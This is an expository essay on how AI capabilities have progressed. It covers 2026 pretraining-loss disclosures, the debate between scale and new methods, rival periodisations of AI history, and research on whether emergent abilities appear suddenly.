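Chinchilla's result made text more valuable, and the supply of good text is limited. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that people had written about 300 trillion usable tokens of public text, and that developers would be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. In a December 2024 talk, Sutskever said that pretraining as the field knew it would end, because computers keep improving but there is only one internet. A year later he called 2020 to 2025 the "age of scaling" and said the field was returning to research.

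By DeepMind's formula, though, loss could still fall some way before developers reach that limit. Training on 300 trillion tokens would reduce the part of the loss due to limited text to 0.04, from 0.25 for GPT-3. Developers can also filter their text better, reuse it, or have models write more. Patel and Han warn that repeating a small, carefully filtered set dozens of times works worse than using a larger, rougher one. They did not test model-written text, whose value they call a crucial open question.

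### The slowdown of 2024 and 2025

In November 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. OpenAI released that model in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, without training it to reason at length. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* reports that Sam Altman warned it "won't crush benchmarks". To many observers, this suggested that the easy gains from pretraining were over.

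OpenAI's own measurements became public only on 22 November 2026, when Pachocki published the loss of its models after pretraining and before any further training. The test text was a sample of OpenAI's private code. According to the notes *GPT 4.5*, members of the GPT-4.5 team had earlier said they valued such a test because the code is not on the web, so a model can't have memorised it.

The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported losses of 0.986 for GPT-3.5, 0.913 for GPT-4, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model in its account of OpenAI's data release, *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026). A model would get a loss of 0.986 if it gave every correct token a probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.761 if it gave every correct token 47%.

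The decline in pretraining loss sped up abruptly in February 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

The reports of a slowdown were therefore right about OpenAI's releases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. But GPT-4.5, the one much larger model of the period, had a clearly lower loss, at 0.876, so making the model bigger still worked. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says that pretraining had never stalled and had merely become boring compared with reinforcement learning.

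The sharp bend could partly be an artefact. OpenAI says its sample of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has questioned whether the curve's shape is real. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens, which might affect the older scores if the company did not correct for the change.

Anthropic's figures provide a partial check, because the company has its own models and its own test. Kaplan (2026) published them on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. (Jared Kaplan led the 2020 scaling-law paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer.) Loss fell by 11% between Claude 1 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, then did not change through two more versions up to February 2025. It fell by another 10% between April and November 2026, counting a model that Anthropic has not released. Figures from two companies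 therefore show a flat stretch followed by a steep one, so the pattern is unlikely to be purely an artefact. However, the flat stretch in Anthropic's figures may only mean that the company reused one pretrained model for all three versions of Sonnet.

The cause of the fall in 2026 is less clear. Pachocki credits long-term research and compute, and says AI systems doing research contributed only a small part. Kaplan says better algorithms account for most of the recent gains, though laboratories still need huge amounts of compute for experiments, generating training text and reinforcement learning. A chart of the same losses against training compute would help most, but OpenAI has not published one, though Raschka has asked for it.

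### What a lower loss leaves out

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it doesn't indicate which abilities a model has. Gwern raised this problem in a 2020 essay, asking how anyone could predict which abilities would emerge at which loss. After OpenAI's disclosure, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, said that nobody on Earth had predicted it.

Pachocki reports that important new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared once loss fell below 0.8, and that breakthroughs on open mathematical problems came at around 0.76. He noticed both thresholds afterwards. He expects more big changes between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. This forecast of general progress may be enough to justify paying for the next model, but it is little help in predicting whether that model will be able to run a laboratory or commit fraud.

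Sceptics have made bad forecasts too. *larger language models may disappoint you*, an essay written after GPT-3, predicted that GPT-3's successors would not be smart in any way that GPT-3 was not, and that their abstract reasoning would achieve little. The proofs that models produced in 2026 refute this. But they don't show that larger pretraining runs were enough, because those models were also trained with reinforcement learning.

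A low loss isn't strictly necessary for ability. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss on ordinary text would be infinite because it would give some correct tokens a probability of zero.

Real models show a less extreme version of the same gap. Kaplan's post compares the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. The figures below are from 机器之心's report.

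| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, and the obvious explanation is that it predicts text better. But o3 scored 22 points higher with almost no change in loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. METR found that the rise in capability scores sped up far less in 2026 than the fall in loss did.

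In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026), Ivanov tried to measure how much progress is not reflected in pretraining loss, using reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with equal pretraining loss, capability scores rose 52% as fast as the best scores overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. On that estimate, about half of these models' recent progress would have happened without any improvement in pretraining. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies directly to the leading closed models.

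Amodei replies that reinforcement learning also improves with scale, so the gains still come from compute. This claim is broader than what the 2020 scaling laws supported. Those laws predict a model's loss from its parameter count and the amount of text and compute used in training, and they would have predicted almost the same loss for GPT-4o and o3.

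## The view that changes of method divide the history into eras

People who explain the history by changes of method think each new period began when someone found a new way to train or use models, and that larger models alone would not have produced it. They start from cases like GPT-4o and o3, which predict text almost equally well even though o3 is far more capable. Some of them believe the new methods brought out abilities that models already had. Others believe the methods changed what models learn from, replacing human text with the results of the models' own actions.

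### Abilities waiting to be released

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the first idea its usual name, "unhobbling", in *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He asks the reader to imagine answering a hard maths problem with the first thing that comes to mind. Even a good mathematician would do badly, and models worked under the same restriction until chain-of-thought prompting let them write out their steps. Unhobbling means removing such restrictions. It doesn't change the base model (the model as it comes out of pretraining), and it often takes only a small fraction of the compute used in pretraining.

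Aschenbrenner's list of such methods includes training on human feedback, chain of thought, scaffolds, tools and longer context windows. His best evidence is a set of METR results on agent tasks, all from the same GPT-4 base model. The base model succeeded on 5% of the tasks, and the version OpenAI first released on 20%. By mid-2024, better fine-tuning, tools and scaffolding had raised the figure to nearly 40%. More pretraining can't explain that rise if the base model stayed the same.

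He also credits scale. By his count, more computing power and more efficient algorithms together gave GPT-4 the equivalent of 30,000 to a million times GPT-2's training compute. He thinks unhobbling added gains of roughly similar size, though he admits the two are hard to compare directly. In his account, a bigger base model makes a chatbot smarter, while unhobbling turns it into something more like a colleague.

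In the essay, Aschenbrenner also estimated that GPT-4 could make good use of only a few hundred tokens of reasoning. He assumed that people think at 100 tokens a minute, so a few hundred tokens equal a few minutes of work, and a million equal about four working weeks. He guessed that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach a model to plan and correct its errors, which would let it work for much longer. OpenAI released the preview of o1 three months after the essay. He also expected models to operate a computer as people do, which agents can now do.

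So he was largely right about which methods would matter. The evidence is weaker for his view that GPT-4 already had most of the raw ability, because the long agent runs of 2026 came after pretraining had improved a great deal. He had thought that agents might need a base model only somewhat better than GPT-4.

### Converting methods into compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, had already tried to put such gains on one scale. They call their measure the compute-equivalent gain:

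compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

C is the compute used to train a model. C′ is the training compute that a model without the new method would need to match the first model's score with the method. Suppose a model scores 40% on a test by itself and 55% with a calculator. If a model without a calculator needs five times as much training compute to score 55%, the calculator's gain is 5.

These estimates come from published results rather than new experiments. On SuperGLUE, the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 did better with examples in its prompt than the 175-billion-parameter version did without them. Both were trained on the same amount of text, so the larger model used 26 times the compute, and adding examples helped the smaller one more than a 26-fold increase in training compute would have. On the maths problems in GSM8K, chain-of-thought prompting improved the 62-billion-parameter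 PaLM more than increasing its size to 540 billion parameters did, a gain equivalent to about 9 times the training compute.

Training compute for notable models has grown by a factor of four to five a year, so a ninefold gain is worth about a year and a half of that growth. Where a method required fine-tuning, this typically took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training, although some methods increased the compute needed for every answer about 100 times.

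But the measure depends heavily on the test. Few-shot prompting was worth a factor of only about 2 on the CoQA reading test. InstructGPT's training was worth a factor of more than 3,900 when people judged how well the model followed instructions, but nothing on many standard language tests. The formula gave a factor of 1.2 million for one combination of fine-tuning on scientific text and voting among answers, tested on a set of competition maths problems. Davidson and colleagues found some of these estimates implausibly high. If larger models barely improve on a test, matching even a modest gain by scaling up takes an enormous amount of compute, so a huge factor may be due more to the test than to the method.

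The chain-of-thought figure is probably also too high. The largest PaLM model had too little training text for its size, so the comparison understates what extra compute can do. When the team repeated the estimate with newer models, the gains were smaller.

The measure is undefined for many agents. A bare language model can't play Minecraft or run a robot in a chemistry laboratory, however long it trains, so there is no C′ to put into the formula. A program that only outputs text has no way to move a robot, whatever it knows, so the missing value alone doesn't show that agents differ in kind from chatbots, although someone who believes in separate eras could take it as evidence that they do.

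### From human text to experience

The second idea is to divide the history by what models learn from. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, divide recent AI into three eras. In the era of simulation, systems such as AlphaZero learned by trial and error in games and other closed problems with a clear score. AlphaZero found new strategies in chess and Go, but such systems could not handle open-ended problems. In the era of human data, language models gained breadth by learning from what people had written, but lost the ability to discover things for themselves. The era of experience is meant to combine this breadth with the ability to discover.

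Proponents of this view argue that imitation can take a model only so far. A model that learns from human text can become competent at most things people write about, but the text doesn't contain proofs that nobody has found. Good text is also running out. They conclude that further progress needs a source of data that improves as the system does. A system's own attempts can provide this data, because a stronger system can attempt harder tasks.

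The reward also has to come from results. A system that learns from an expert's judgements of cake recipes on paper can't discover a good recipe that the expert fails to appreciate. It can if people bake the cakes and report how they taste. People still supply the reward, but they base it on what happened rather than on what they expected to happen.

Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for formal mathematics. It started with about 100,000 human-written proofs, then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. In 2024 it reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They concluded that the transition "may have already started", even for language models.

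By their own criteria, the new era is still only partly here. They expected agents to act in the world and get rewards from it, and coding agents that train on test results do this in a limited way. The Navier–Stokes proof is the sort of discovery they had in mind. But they also expected an agent to keep learning through one long stream of experience, and today's agents keep the same parameters throughout a job and carry little to the next one except notes in files.

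In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel similarly complains that companies build special training environments to teach models to use a web browser or Excel, whereas people don't have to rehearse every program they might need. Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that never stop learning from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and his co-founder Khurram Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake".

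DeepSeek's R1 shows how blurred the boundary is. Silver and Sutton quote DeepSeek's work as a sign of the coming era. But they also place training in the era of human data if it rewards reasoning for matching human experts' answers, and R1's maths training compared its results with reference answers. They acknowledge in a footnote that experience and human data aren't exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience, but that experience includes people.

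Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue in *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years* that as systems learn more, the human contribution "relocates" rather than withdraws. This description fits R1 better. People still had to choose the questions and build the checks for R1-Zero, even though DeepSeek's staff did not write out solutions for it to copy.

### The proposed divisions side by side

Others have divided up the same years. Shunyu Yao, who led the work on ReAct, argues in *The Second Half* (2025) that AI is at half-time. He says reinforcement learning has finally begun to generalise, so that one recipe works for software, olympiad maths and operating a computer. He thinks the hard part from now on is choosing problems and measuring progress on them. Sutskever places an "age of scaling" between two ages of research. OpenAI's five levels, from 2024, rank systems by what they can do.

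| Proposed by | What changes at a boundary | Periods |
|---|---|---|
| Kaliaperumal | How people get a model to do a task | Fine-tuning, 2018–2019; prompting with examples, 2020–2021; instruction following, 2022–2023; reasoning and agents, 2024–2026 |
| Silver and Sutton | What systems learn from | Simulation, with AlphaZero; human data, with language models; experience, starting with AlphaProof in 2024 |
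| Sutskever | Whether progress comes from new ideas or from enlarging a known recipe | Research, 2012–2020; scaling, 2020–2025; research again since then |
| Yao | Which part of the work is hardest | Finding methods, until 2025; defining and evaluating problems, since then |
| OpenAI | What a system can do | Chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators, organisations (no dates) |
| Franco and colleagues | What people think intelligence is | Successive answers over 70 years |

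Silver and Sutton drew their eras on a chart of how much of the field's effort and computation went into reinforcement learning. The curve is a sketch and does not plot measured data. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* describes it as running from 2014 to 2024, peaking around AlphaZero and recovering with AlphaProof.

In his list of past breakthroughs, Yao pairs Deep Blue with search, AlphaGo with deep reinforcement learning, GPT-4 with scaling and OpenAI's o-series with reasoning. He therefore counts scaling as one method among others, which complicates the argument between scale and method.

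A scheme can also use a different criterion for each boundary. *Transformation of Large Language Models* (Rabby and Ason, 2026) divides the history into four periods: before the transformer, the transformer, instruction-tuned and open-source models, and multimodal agents. The first boundary is based on a network design, the second on a training method and a way of releasing models, and the third partly on whether models handle images and sound. The paper concludes that the field went through "fundamental paradigm shifts" rather than incremental improvements. But its scheme puts BERT and GPT-3 in the same period, although BERT needed labelled data for every task and GPT-3 did not.

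### Three awkward cases

Kaliaperumal places GPT-2 in the fine-tuning period because its results without fine-tuning were not yet competitive, but most of GPT-3's weren't either. The prompting period began in 2019 if the method only had to work at all, but 2020 is too early for most tasks if it had to match fine-tuning. The 2020 date fits a test between these two, which is whether someone with no labelled data had a good reason to try prompting.

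The step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is also a problem for the view that changes of method divide the history into eras. GPT-3 had over 100 times as many parameters but was trained in much the same way, and Aschenbrenner himself calls the step basically a simple increase in scale. Most histories start the modern period here, so that boundary owes more to size than to a new way of training.

WebGPT was an agent built in 2021, in the middle of Kaliaperumal's few-shot period. OpenAI fine-tuned it on demonstrations and then on human comparisons, so it used the methods of three of his periods but hardly depended on few-shot prompting, the method of the period it was built in. WebGPT fits Silver and Sutton's scheme better. It acted in a browser and saw the results, but its rewards came from people's opinions of its answers, which puts it in the era of human data.

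Davidson and colleagues estimate that increasing the number of WebGPT's demonstrations eightfold improved performance as much as using about 13 times the training compute would have. Although the method was effective, the era of agents did not begin until about three years later, so the date of an invention can be a poor guide to when it changes what most people do.

OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and the full model in December, and Kaliaperumal uses the December date. The three-month difference doesn't matter for a period that lasts years, but it affects the order of events within it. He writes that reasoning models came first and that agents "then" changed the task itself, but his first agent result, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified, is from October 2024. His order therefore holds only if o1 is dated from its preview. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not a reasoning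 model of o1's kind, so agents were already making progress on real software without that sort of training.

van Duijn and colleagues would draw the line elsewhere again. They call agents "another paradigm shift" because more of the learning now happens while a model is in use and less of it during training. By that criterion GPT-3's few-shot prompting looks like an early member of the agent era, at least if improving from examples in a prompt counts as learning.

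### When two divisions conflict

Dividing the history into eras helps people decide which results they can compare. A score from a single answer and a score from an agent that can run tests and try again measure different things, even on the same problems. *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, an RLHF Book lecture for people who train models, uses eras for this purpose, with one for each method of prompting, grading and benchmarking.

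Two ways of dividing the history can have different dates and both be right if they use different criteria. Kaliaperumal puts a boundary at instruction following in 2022, but Silver and Sutton don't put one there because people continued to supply the data.

The real conflicts are about causes or about what will happen next. Silver and Sutton wrote in 2025 that progress from supervised learning on human data was "demonstrably slowing", and later that year Sutskever declared the age of scaling over. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell sharply in 2026, which contradicts any reading of these claims as saying that pretraining could yield little further improvement. The drop counts less against Sutskever, because he predicted a return to research and Kaplan credits better algorithms for most of the recent gains. Silver and Sutton could reply that models, rather than people, may have written some of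 the new training text.

Franco and colleagues ask whether the recent acceleration is "a change in kind or a change in budget", and suspect that benchmark curves can't settle it. They have a point, because a curve of the best scores over time combines the effects of bigger budgets and new methods. Comparisons that hold one of the two fixed are more useful. GPT-4 Turbo did far better on SWE-bench with a loop than without one, so method matters even when the model doesn't change. GPT-3 was trained in eight sizes with the same method, and the results show that size matters too.

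Reasoning models may reflect both a change of method and an increase in scale. Rewarding a model for correct results was a different kind of training from imitating text, but it also gave OpenAI a new way to use compute, and o1 kept improving as the company used more.

### Did the methods have to wait for larger models?

People who credit scale can reasonably reply that each method worked only once models were large enough, so growth in scale determined when each era could begin. Chain-of-thought prompting and instruction tuning both made small models worse at some tasks. On GSM8K, for example, chain of thought had a compute-equivalent gain of about 9 at one size of PaLM and below 1 at a smaller one. Small versions of Toolformer also struggled to learn to use tools. Davidson and colleagues accept the general pattern and expect further growth to make new methods possible.

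The pattern has exceptions, such as the small InstructGPT that people preferred to the full GPT-3. On a test of truthfulness, a 760-million-parameter model gained more from WebGPT's training and from choosing among several answers than it would have from growing to 175 billion parameters. In another experiment that Davidson and colleagues describe, small models wrote programming puzzles, solved them and trained on the solutions that a computer had checked. The smallest model improved by more than the difference in performance between it and a model 22 times its size.

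"Large enough" also isn't a fixed size. In 2026, Kaliaperumal tested a small open model on GSM8K problems. It did about as well as the largest PaLM had with chain of thought in 2022, though it had less than a three-hundredth of the parameters. The small model benefited from later training text and instruction tuning, and the test used 100 problems, so its score has a margin of error of about ten points either way.

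Researchers probably couldn't see that some of these methods worked, especially chain of thought, until models were large enough, but that doesn't mean the methods added little. GPT-4o's pretraining loss suggests that it was already large enough for reasoning training when OpenAI released it in May 2024, yet it did far worse than o1 on the AIME.

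## Do new abilities arrive suddenly?

Dividing the history into eras makes most sense if models changed abruptly at the boundaries. A milestone such as GPT-3's arithmetic marks a real break in what models can do if the ability appears suddenly at some model size, but if the ability grows steadily, the apparent jump may come from a test on which models score near zero until they are almost good enough to answer correctly.

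"Suddenly" can mean that performance jumps from one level to another with nothing in between, that nobody could have predicted the change from weaker models, or that the change made a large difference to users. An ability can have any of these properties without the others, but people often cite evidence for one as proof of another.

### The case for jumps

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent when smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' scores. On a chart, scores stay near chance as training compute grows, then rise well above it. They listed dozens of examples, including these three:

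| Task | Model family | Parameters when scores rose above chance | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| MMLU | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

GPT-3 scored at chance on the word-meaning task, and its developers blamed this on the model reading only from left to right. PaLM also reads from left to right, but its scores jumped between the 62-billion-parameter version, which took about as much compute to train as GPT-3, and the 540-billion-parameter version.

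GPT-3's arithmetic improved sharply between two neighbouring model sizes. The 13-billion-parameter model failed at almost everything beyond two-digit sums, while the full model, more than 13 times as large, got most three-digit sums right. But Brown and colleagues found that performance on most of their word puzzles, such as unscrambling anagrams, improved fairly smoothly with model size.

The two papers put the jump in arithmetic at different model sizes. In the GPT-3 paper, the big rise comes at 175 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues used a different test and looked for the first model to beat chance, which had 13 billion.

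The size a model needs for a task also depends on how it is built and trained. Wei and colleagues found 14 tasks on which the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while the full GPT-3 did not. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 got every problem right on a set of simple additions and subtractions.

### How a test can create a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has five tokens and earns credit only if all five are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its score is:

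P(all five right) = p⁵

| Accuracy on each token | All 5 tokens right | All 20 tokens right | Average wrong tokens out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | under 0.01% | 2.5 |
| 0.80 | 33% | 1% | 1.0 |
| 0.90 | 59% | 12% | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 36% | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 0.05 |

As accuracy on each token rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the five-token score more than doubles and the 20-token score rises from almost zero to over a third. The number of wrong tokens, by contrast, falls in proportion to the error rate. Since loss falls smoothly as models grow, the probability of each correct token should rise smoothly too, but a strict test of long answers can make that rise look sudden.

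Multiple-choice tests can hide gradual progress in a different way. If the probability a model gives to the correct one of two options rises from 0.45 to 0.49 to 0.51, its score on that question goes from 0 to 0 to 1. Small tests can also hide early progress. A model that is right once in a thousand attempts will score zero on a 100-question test about 90% of the time.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four sizes of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The share of exactly correct answers jumped as model size increased. When the team instead counted the token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to correct each answer, the same outputs improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, the team found that even the smallest model beat chance on exact answers.

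The team then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks from many researchers. At most five of its 39 preferred metrics showed possible jumps. More than 92% of the jumps that Wei had identified by hand appeared under two metrics: exact match, which requires the whole answer to be right, and the ordinary multiple-choice score. The 92% figure is weaker evidence than it seems if most tasks use those two metrics anyway.

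Schaeffer and colleagues tested this more directly, using tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had shown jumps under the multiple-choice score. The jumps disappeared when the team switched to the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. The team could also create jumps by changing the metric. Small image networks improved smoothly at reproducing pictures, but appeared to gain the ability suddenly when the team counted only pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff.

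These experiments show that a sharp rise in a test score doesn't prove that the model itself changed sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't rule out sharp changes.

### Are the changes really discontinuous?

The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Wei and colleagues had already reported that on six BIG-Bench tasks, loss on the correct answer improved even among models whose scores stayed near chance. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) had earlier reported the same for GPT-3's arithmetic.

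That paper also asked the GPT-3 models who the first and second US presidents were. The smallest gave the right names almost no probability. Larger ones treated both questions as being about a president, but mostly answered "George Washington" to each. Only even larger models told the two questions apart. Loss fell smoothly with model size, though a user would have noticed distinct stages.

Some performance curves still bend sharply under a smoother measure. Replying to critics in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei cites a task of transliterating from the phonetic alphabet, where the loss curve bends sharply at the model size at which the score rises. He also cites jumps in metrics that give partial credit. That evidence is weaker, because simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues show that two such metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, can change sharply when the per-token error changes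 only slightly.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted test scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same kind of text and tested them on 12 datasets during training. On eight datasets, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark, and the GSM8K maths problems in English and Chinese), all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then improved gradually.

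Models of different sizes followed the same curve, so a small model trained for longer could match a larger one with the same loss. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found much the same in small models trained to recall sequences, except that the smallest model departed slightly from the pattern on one skill. (The figure of 2.2 depends on the text and tokens that Du's team used, so it isn't comparable with the losses OpenAI published in 2026.)

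Du and colleagues checked whether the scoring had created the threshold on the two exam benchmarks. The probability of the correct answer, a smooth measure, also stayed flat until loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score improved earlier, but it can improve without the model learning any answers. On a four-option question, a model that is completely confident in a random option averages a Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives each option 25% gets 0.75. Lower is better, yet neither model does better than chance at identifying the answer. Wei and colleagues found that larger models became less extreme in this way on three BIG-Bench tasks, so part of LaMDA's smooth improvement may reflect a change in confidence rather than ability.

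Du's team found a bend in the curve, with no gap between one level and the next. Later work suggests that gaps can appear in single training runs.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training data. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that did well and one that did badly, with few in between. The split remained under a smooth measure based on loss.

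As the models grew, the share of them in the successful group rose gradually. Suppose the chance of success is 10% at one size, 40% at the next and 90% at the largest. A laboratory that trains one model of each size has a 49% chance of seeing two failures followed by a success, which looks like a threshold. Averages over many runs at each size would show a steady climb. Laboratories rarely train a very large model more than once, so readers can't tell from published curves whether an ability has a real threshold or just becomes steadily more likely with size.

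This experiment also had a real threshold. No model with fewer than three layers could do the 40-digit sums, and successful models appeared abruptly at three. But most runs did not succeed until the models were much larger, so the size at which a single model's performance jumps can greatly overstate the size an ability requires.

The team found a similar split in a real language model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters. They made 80 copies, replaced the last layers of each with random numbers, and retrained them on news text mixed with some MMLU questions. With the right mixture, some copies scored almost nothing and others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. A version three times as large reliably reached about that score or better. The low-scoring copies had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, so the experiment is better evidence about learning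 a format than about gaining knowledge.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of Pythia models, a public set with copies saved throughout training. It tests ten random seeds at each of five sizes. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all ten models learned it at each of the two largest sizes, 160 and 410 million parameters. The models that learned the task did so at very different times, with larger ones learning it earlier on average.

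In one training run that researchers examined closely, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two saved copies of the model, typically 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The rise coincided with new patterns in the model's attention, which determine which earlier tokens it draws on. When the researchers copied these patterns into the version saved just before the jump, most of the ability appeared there too. This is good evidence of a rapid change inside the model that the scoring method can't explain, though it comes from small models and very simple tasks, often a single prompt.

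Such changes can occur even when the overall loss falls smoothly. One proposal, summarised in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026), is that networks learn many separate skills, the most common ones first. If each skill arrives abruptly but at a different time, the average loss across all of them still falls smoothly.

Some skills appear abruptly within a training run. There is much weaker evidence that models gain broad abilities suddenly as they get bigger, and random variation can explain some of the apparent cases.

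### Could anyone have predicted them?

Stanford's AI institute, HAI, ran an article on the mirage paper with the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". That goes well beyond what the paper showed. Schaeffer and colleagues found smooth curves by rescoring existing models. But a forecaster has to choose the smooth measure in advance, extrapolate it to a larger model, and work out the score it implies on the test that matters.

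The last step is difficult even when the first two are easy. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares the problem to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump increases steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. The hurdle's height is known in advance, but researchers may not know which smaller steps a complex reasoning task requires until a model has solved it.

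Wei notes that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's results from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute, but that other abilities could not be predicted even from models trained with half the compute. Scores are much easier to forecast once they have started to rise, because forecasters can then extend the trend.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to get a trend earlier. A model that scores at chance with a few examples in its prompt may do better after fine-tuning on the task. The more fine-tuning data it gets, the weaker the model can be and still beat chance. The team described each curve as a flat line with a bend:

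score = chance level + slope × max(E − loss, 0)

Here E is the pretraining loss at which scores start to rise. Snell's team fine-tuned partly trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on different amounts of data and measured how E changed. They then extrapolated the trend to the few examples that fit in a prompt, and checked the forecast against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

All four forecasts were within 0.1 of the true loss. The method worked on MMLU and GSM8K using models trained with about a quarter of the necessary compute, and on two other tests using models trained with about half. Training compute usually grows four- to fivefold a year, so a fourfold gap gives about a year's warning. The team tested the method on abilities that larger models already had, and one of the intermediate GSM8K forecasts narrowly missed.

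Meta's Llama 2 models, which have up to 70 billion parameters, solved almost none of APPS, a set of hard programming problems. Snell and colleagues predicted that a larger version trained on the same text would begin to solve them at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but they could not check this forecast. They warn that the method may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

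Some jumps are therefore partly predictable, but only a short way ahead and only for a task that someone has already thought to test. Pachocki linked capabilities to particular losses at OpenAI, but he didn't predict these thresholds. He identified them after the models had crossed them.

### Do they matter in use?

A smooth, predictable change can still matter a great deal. Wei gives the example of asking a chatbot for 15 + 23. The user wants 38, and 37 is of little use even though it is closer than −2.591. A strict test can misrepresent how a model improves and still measure exactly what the user needs.

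GPT-3's best-known result came from fairly steady improvement with model size. With examples in the prompt, the eight models, from smallest to largest, scored 7%, 16%, 27%, 32%, 42%, 52%, 58% and 71% on the TriviaQA quiz. The largest model beat the best earlier system, which scored 68%. Wei and colleagues don't count results like this as emergent, but they credit them with helping to shift researchers from single-task models to general-purpose ones. The sudden change was in which system people had reason to use, and it depended on how well the competing system scored.

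It is less clear whether agents' abilities arrive suddenly. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness of new abilities as contested, and the studies it cites on this concern language models' answers, not long agent runs. Agent benchmarks usually give credit only for a finished task, so small changes in reliability at each step can produce large changes in the score.

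On the SWE-bench Verified bugs that would take a person one to four hours, GPT-5 fixed 26% and Claude Opus 5 fixed 90% less than a year later. If uncorrected errors occur independently and any one makes the attempt fail, those scores imply that the average number of uncorrected errors per task fell thirteenfold, from about 1.3 to 0.1, so the all-or-nothing scoring didn't create the improvement. Two models released between them scored 76.4% and 82.6% overall, which suggests a rapid climb rather than a single leap, though the models came from two companies and may not form one trend.

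## Does a model learn from the examples in its prompt?

Brown and colleagues meant the name "in-context learning" to be neutral. In a footnote, they leave open whether the model learns a new task from scratch when it answers or recognises a pattern from its training. Researchers disagree about what the examples do while they are in the prompt.

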